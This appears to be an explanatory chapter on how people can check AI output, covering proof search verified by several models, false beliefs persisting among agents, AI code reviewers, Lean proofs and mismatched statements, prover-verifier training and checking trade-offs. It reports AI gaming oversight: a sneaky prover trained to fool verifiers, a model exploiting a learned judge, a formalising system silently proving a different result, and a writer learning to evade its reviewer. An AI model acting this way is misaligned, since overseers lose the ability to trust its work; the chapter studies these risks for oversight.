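In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) used AI agents to search for proofs about an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what fraction of a conversation an adversary can erase before the message can't be recovered. No formal proof checker was available, so three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all had to approve each claimed solution.

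In three runs, 12 claimed solutions reached the verifiers. Gemini approved three that GPT rejected, and called one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged those three proofs, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem. They also didn't try asking one model several times, so they can't say whether the second opinion had to come from a different model.

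The system would probably have rejected a correct proof too. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude's reply was unreadable or the connection failed, and the software recorded this as a rejection. Since approval had to be unanimous, none of those ten solutions could have passed, even if it was correct. The runs finished normally and the operators saw what looked like unanimous rejections, so they discovered the problem only when they went through the detailed logs.

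The system also stored refutations in its memory as if they were facts. The agents shared a library of proved statements, and another model added to it from both proofs and reviews. Of the 93 statements added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one case, a reviewer had derived a result from a faulty equation, and the model added the result without mentioning that the equation was faulty. Agents consulted the library 1,469 times, and 174 of the answers cited at least one of the 24 statements. The researchers did not test whether this caused errors in any later proof.

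### False beliefs that agents keep

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested whether AI agents give up a false belief after a correction. In the main experiments, five honest agents and one fabricator exchanged messages for ten rounds. The fabricator promoted an invented claim, for example that a nonexistent product belonged to a certain category. Each agent kept a private memory and could search a small simulated web, where the fabricator and any agent that accepted the claim published articles supporting it.

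The models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when the researchers simply asked about them. After ten rounds, between 34% and 96% of the honest agents accepted the claims, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. In a separate test with two small models, the researchers removed the fabricator after round five but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point.

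| What the researchers did | Agents that accepted the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| Removed the fabricator only | 84.4% |
| Reminded agents from the start to think independently | 79.7% |
| Labelled the original web pages as official from the start | 83.4% |
| Added articles refuting the claim, from round six | 57.1% |
| Sent every agent a correction, from round six | 27.8% |

Specific corrections worked much better than general warnings, as they did with people. But more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after receiving the correction themselves. The experiment measured only whether agents said they accepted a claim, not whether they used it in later reasoning, so it doesn't show that they have the same continued influence effect as people. The agents also had some reason to believe the claims, since the supporting articles were still online and agents that accepted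 the claims kept adding more.

An operator can delete a false claim from AI agents' memories and shared documents, which nobody can do with people. This makes the last step of refutation much easier, but only if the operator knows everywhere the claim has gone. In the proof search, the library did not record which statements came from refutations, so a later agent could not tell them from the others.

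### Who checks the reviewer?

The best case for AI reviewers is that they can find errors with much less computation than a model needs to write the output. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer with different amounts of computation on bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation that the code-writing model had used. With less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so the test left out any that nobody had noticed before.

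Critics argue that such reviewers only shift the work from finding errors to checking the reviewer. *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in which measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Getting those means either doing the work the judge was supposed to save or using a stronger judge, whose accuracy someone then has to measure too.

It is fairly easy to measure what share of an AI reviewer's flags are correct, because people judge the flags anyway, but much harder to measure how many errors it misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the reviewer flags 90 of them and none of the correct ones. The other 910 include ten wrong drafts. To find most of those, people would have to check all 910, which takes about 180 hours at 12 minutes each, and longer if the errors the AI missed are also hard for people to spot. Planting known errors and counting how many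 the reviewer catches takes less time, but the result may not apply to errors that occur naturally.

The regress argument is weaker than it sounds because nobody has to repeat these measurements for every output. A company that reviews 100,000 pull requests a day could easily justify 180 hours of auditing. But, as with the clean audits discussed earlier, a new version of either model would need a new audit, and high-stakes work would need a much larger one.

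OpenAI's reviewer and its code writer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same errors, and the writer could learn to produce code that the reviewer doesn't question. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in AI-written and human-written code. The two rates are similar, which they take as a sign that the reviewer still works. But a bug that both writer and reviewer miss produces no comment, so it doesn't affect either rate. The company also tracks how often merged code later needs a fix, which can reveal such bugs, but only after they have caused trouble. Some engineers have begun to treat the reviewer's thumbs-up as a sign that code is safe to deploy, according to Trębacz.

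## Outputs that come with their own proof or evidence

When an AI reviewer approves a piece of code, an engineer learns only that the reviewer found nothing wrong. An overseer can also require the system that produced the work to supply evidence that is easy to check, and reject anything that arrives without it. The system has to do more work to produce this evidence, but the overseer is spared most of the effort of refuting errors, since nobody has to show that a rejected output is wrong.

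Computer scientists already had a version of this called proof-carrying code, in which a computer runs a stranger's program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules. Reddy M and Karmakar take the name of their paper from it. The curl project could have used a cruder form by accepting only reports that included a script triggering the flaw. An isolated computer could have run each script in minutes, while the team was spending hours on each report. This would have kept out invented flaws, but the project would also have lost reports from people who had noticed a real flaw and couldn't write the script.

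An overseer saves more work when a computer can check more of the evidence. The table lists common forms of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What a computer can confirm | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on those inputs | Whether the tests cover what matters |
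| Exact quotation with its source | The words appear in the source | Whether they support the claim, and whether the source is reliable |
| Readable explanation | Very little | Every step |

### A small proof in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
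  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

Everything between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2 × k, so doubling a number always gives an even one. The second line is the proof. It sets k to n and uses `omega`, a routine that searches for proofs in simple arithmetic, to show that n + n = 2 × n. If it had set k to n + 1 instead, the equation would have been false and Lean would have rejected the proof.

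A bug in Lean's `omega` routine would not normally let a false theorem through, because the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks each step of the routine's proof against the rules of logic. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote a proof, or how honest the author was. The kernel can have bugs too, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, mentions one that affected its soundness. Still, examining one kernel closely is much easier than examining every proof it checks.

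Lean also rejects true steps if the author hasn't justified them in a form it accepts. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman shows a partly written proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Lean has marked an error on a line meant to show that a fraction's numerator and denominator have no common factor. This is true because Lean keeps its fractions in lowest terms, but the author still has to justify it.

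That strictness used to make formal proofs extremely laborious. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, reports that the formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November came with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

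Checking the proof doesn't require anyone to read those lines, but it does require a computer that can run them. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat proof, the author's own computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches what its author claims in ordinary language.

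Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually discover the mistake.

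A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If someone writing the theorem about doubling forgot the 2 and wrote that n + n = k for some k, the statement would still be true, and easy to prove by taking k to be n + n. Lean would accept the proof, even though the theorem would have nothing to do with even numbers.

Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such a slip in a short statement. But Lean's standard library doesn't yet define everything that modern mathematics uses, so some statements rest on thousands of lines of new definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of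 which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter for the statement. At ten lines a minute, a person could read those 5,600 lines in a little over nine hours, while all the code would take more than 400 hours. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, since nobody could have proved it if it were, but weaker evidence that it isn't accidentally too easy.

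Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

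### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids too, the permanent is the same sum as the determinant without the minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications computes the permanent of an n × n grid in a number of steps polynomial in n.

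According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's proof gives the slightly weaker exponent 5/4. A polynomial such as n^k equals e^(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

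Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean code in 324 files. No mathematician had checked the paper when Anthropic released it, which would have been a reason to wait if the proof were conventional. But Aaronson considers the Lean versions a much higher standard of certainty than a journal normally requires. A referee who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read the formal statement and its definitions instead of the 70 pages. OpenAI's separate proof of the same conjecture is further reassurance.

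### The Yang–Mills proof

Stating the right theorem was harder in physics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from publication while they checked it. They accepted it in November.

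*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a problem like this, a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one that OpenAI announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed.

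The proof checker made it unnecessary for Douglas and colleagues to referee the argument, but they still had to understand the problem. In a statement on 3 November, they described their work as comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. More than a week after the announcement, these five eminent specialists were still working on it.

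The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker can't detect this because it only checks whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

### The written proof and the reasons behind it

Most people learn from the written paper, not the Lean code, and the two may not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding some formal proof of a statement from translating a written proof faithfully, step by step. An AI system that gets stuck on a faulty step in the paper can still succeed at the first task by proving something else without disclosing the change. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added force, can break down. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

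They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. This rules out a perfect translator, but is little help in estimating how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. If the formal statement is right, a mismatch between the paper's proof and the Lean proof doesn't put the theorem in doubt. The mismatch does matter to readers who want to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that step.

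Even a correct written proof can be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses a proof that extends his own work on quantum games. He guesses that he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but says he still wouldn't understand why anyone would have tried this approach. This matters less for oversight than for mathematics, since an overseer mainly has to decide whether to accept the result. But an overseer who doesn't understand why a method works will also find it harder to notice when a later claim applies it to a case it doesn't cover.

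Friedman calls believing a result because Lean checked it "basically an appeal to authority". He would claim to know that OpenAI's theorems are true only after studying them himself. Few people could meet that standard for 722 papers. Unlike most authorities, Lean is open to inspection, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its checks.

### Running the program

Most programs don't come with a formal proof, but many can come with tests. A test takes a computer very little time and shows definitively whether a program works on one input, but it can't establish that the program works on others. If the system that wrote the program also chose the tests, it can choose ones that the program passes. The overseer does better to choose the inputs after seeing the program, for the same reason that a spot check has to be unpredictable. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment found that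 simple tests can all pass on a program that is mostly wrong.

Even limited testing can make training with a learned judge more reliable. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a judge that never ran the model's output. The judge's scores rose, but the model's true score, measured by running its output, fell by 90%. When they instead updated the same judge with real results for about a tenth of the output, the true score stayed about six times as high. It also stayed higher than when another language model supplied the corrections.

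### Quotations and citations

A written report can't be tested by running it, but it can quote its sources exactly. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a source exists and contains the quoted words. This check would expose the invented books in Deloitte's report and the nonexistent McKinsey study behind the loyalty-points figure, if the program had access to the literature. A person still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

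Putting a supporting quotation next to each claim could save a lot of checking time. At the pace of the experts in Huang and colleagues' study, checking a report with 300 claims would take over three working weeks. If the quotations cut each check to three minutes, checking the report would take 15 hours.

But a quotation can also persuade people not to check, or mislead those who do. Wen and colleagues' trained model, for example, used genuine quotations to support wrong answers. A fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) shows the same trade-off with explanations. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), participants who received explanations from a language model worked more efficiently but also accepted answers that were convincingly wrong.

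A shorter checking time is not enough to show that evidence helps. A fair test of citations would pair some claims with real sources that don't support them, and count how many of those claims readers approve. If readers are faster only because they trust the footnote, false approvals will rise.

### Training models to be checkable

An explanation in plain language is the weakest form of evidence because a person has to judge every step. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, but that doesn't matter if the steps support the conclusion.

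OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In Kirchner, Chen and colleagues' *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a strong model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems with known answers, and a weaker model, the verifier, judged the solutions. Training alternated between the two:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
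2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.
3. The verifier trained again, now with the new sneaky solutions among its examples.

As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weak reader could follow. People with little time also found these solutions easier to check. But the prover solved only 60% of the problems, while a model trained purely to get the right answer solved 80%. The researchers called this loss the legibility tax.

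Whether readability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much checking time it saves. With an ideal checker, 100 checks yield 80 usable answers from the accurate model and 60 from the readable one, so the readable model gives more usable answers per hour of checking only if each check takes less than three-quarters as long.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to answer correctly. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, which again makes the verifier harder to fool.

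The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems and the translator on 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. In Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, accuracy was 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, and they acknowledge that this may have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

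The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check, and the models were small and old. Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, about 43% of its neat solutions were wrong. If these look as orderly as the right ones, they could mislead a hurried reader more than the solver's untidy originals would. The training discourages this by penalising the translator for making the solver's mistakes too convincing. But both methods need the right answers during training, so developers have to hope that the models will still write clearly when the answers aren't known.

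### What it costs to reject when in doubt

An overseer who rejects everything unproven will also reject some correct work. This hardly happens in the best case, such as checking the product of two grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 grids, A and B, in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A computer can check a claimed product C with a test named after Rūsiņš Freivalds. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, then compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million multiplications. The two results always agree if C is right and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Ten repetitions take about 30 million multiplications and miss a wrong answer less than once in a thousand.

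This kind of verification can accept a wrong answer but never rejects a right one. With human reviewers, right answers can also be rejected, because people misread things and get tired, and an honest AI system sometimes answers a fair question poorly. Zhang and colleagues analyse a review process that allows for both kinds of error. The reviewer asks for one detail at a time and checks it. The claim passes once it has survived enough checks, and fails at the first failed check or when the reviewer runs out of time.

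Suppose each check lets a wrong output through at most half the time, and a right output fails a check by mistake 3% of the time. After k checks, a wrong output has survived with a probability of at most 0.5^k and a right one with a probability of 0.97^k. For 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, this gives:

| Checks each output must pass | Wrong outputs accepted, at most | Right outputs refused |
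|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 79 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 127 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 173 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 236 |

For every additional wrong output stopped, increasing the number of checks from five to seven rejects about 20 more correct ones, and increasing it from seven to ten rejects more than 90. That tradeoff may be sensible for code that controls a power station, but not for restaurant recommendations.

Smaller checks can reduce the effort of reviewing if people make fewer mistakes on them. In an example about multiplying grids of numbers, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person could meet their targets for both kinds of error with five small random checks, but not by putting the same effort into redoing the multiplication. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. Their simulations used a language model in place of the reviewer, and the answers it accepted were more accurate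 than the rest for some models and questions but not for others.

The refused outputs are not necessarily lost, because the system can try again, but retries also give wrong answers more chances to pass. With seven checks, a wrong output passes at most 0.8% of the time, but if the system can submit 100 versions of it, the chance that at least one passes could reach 54%. The overseer therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require more checks of each one. Resubmitting doesn't help against a sound proof checker, which rejects an invalid proof every time.

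### Claims that can't carry their evidence

For some claims, nobody can supply this kind of evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which no one knows how to turn into a statement that a proof checker could settle. The system can still attach data and calculations that a person or program can check, but until someone runs the experiment, people have to judge whether those make the target promising.

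Forecasts have to wait for the outcome. A developer can reward them afterwards with a scoring rule that favours honest probabilities, such as a penalty of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25. But one outcome says very little about one forecast. To tell whether events that a system gives a 70% chance really happen 70% of the time and not 60%, with a 5% risk of error either way, an overseer needs about 240 independent outcomes. For forecasts about the next decade, those arrive too late to help with the decision.

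Judgements of value are harder still, because waiting doesn't settle them. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. If an AI system recommends that a city build a clinic instead of a school, it can document what each would cost and how many people would use it, but no document can prove how much a shorter wait for a doctor is worth compared with a smaller class. An overseer who rejected everything without proof would have to reject both that recommendation and the opposite one.
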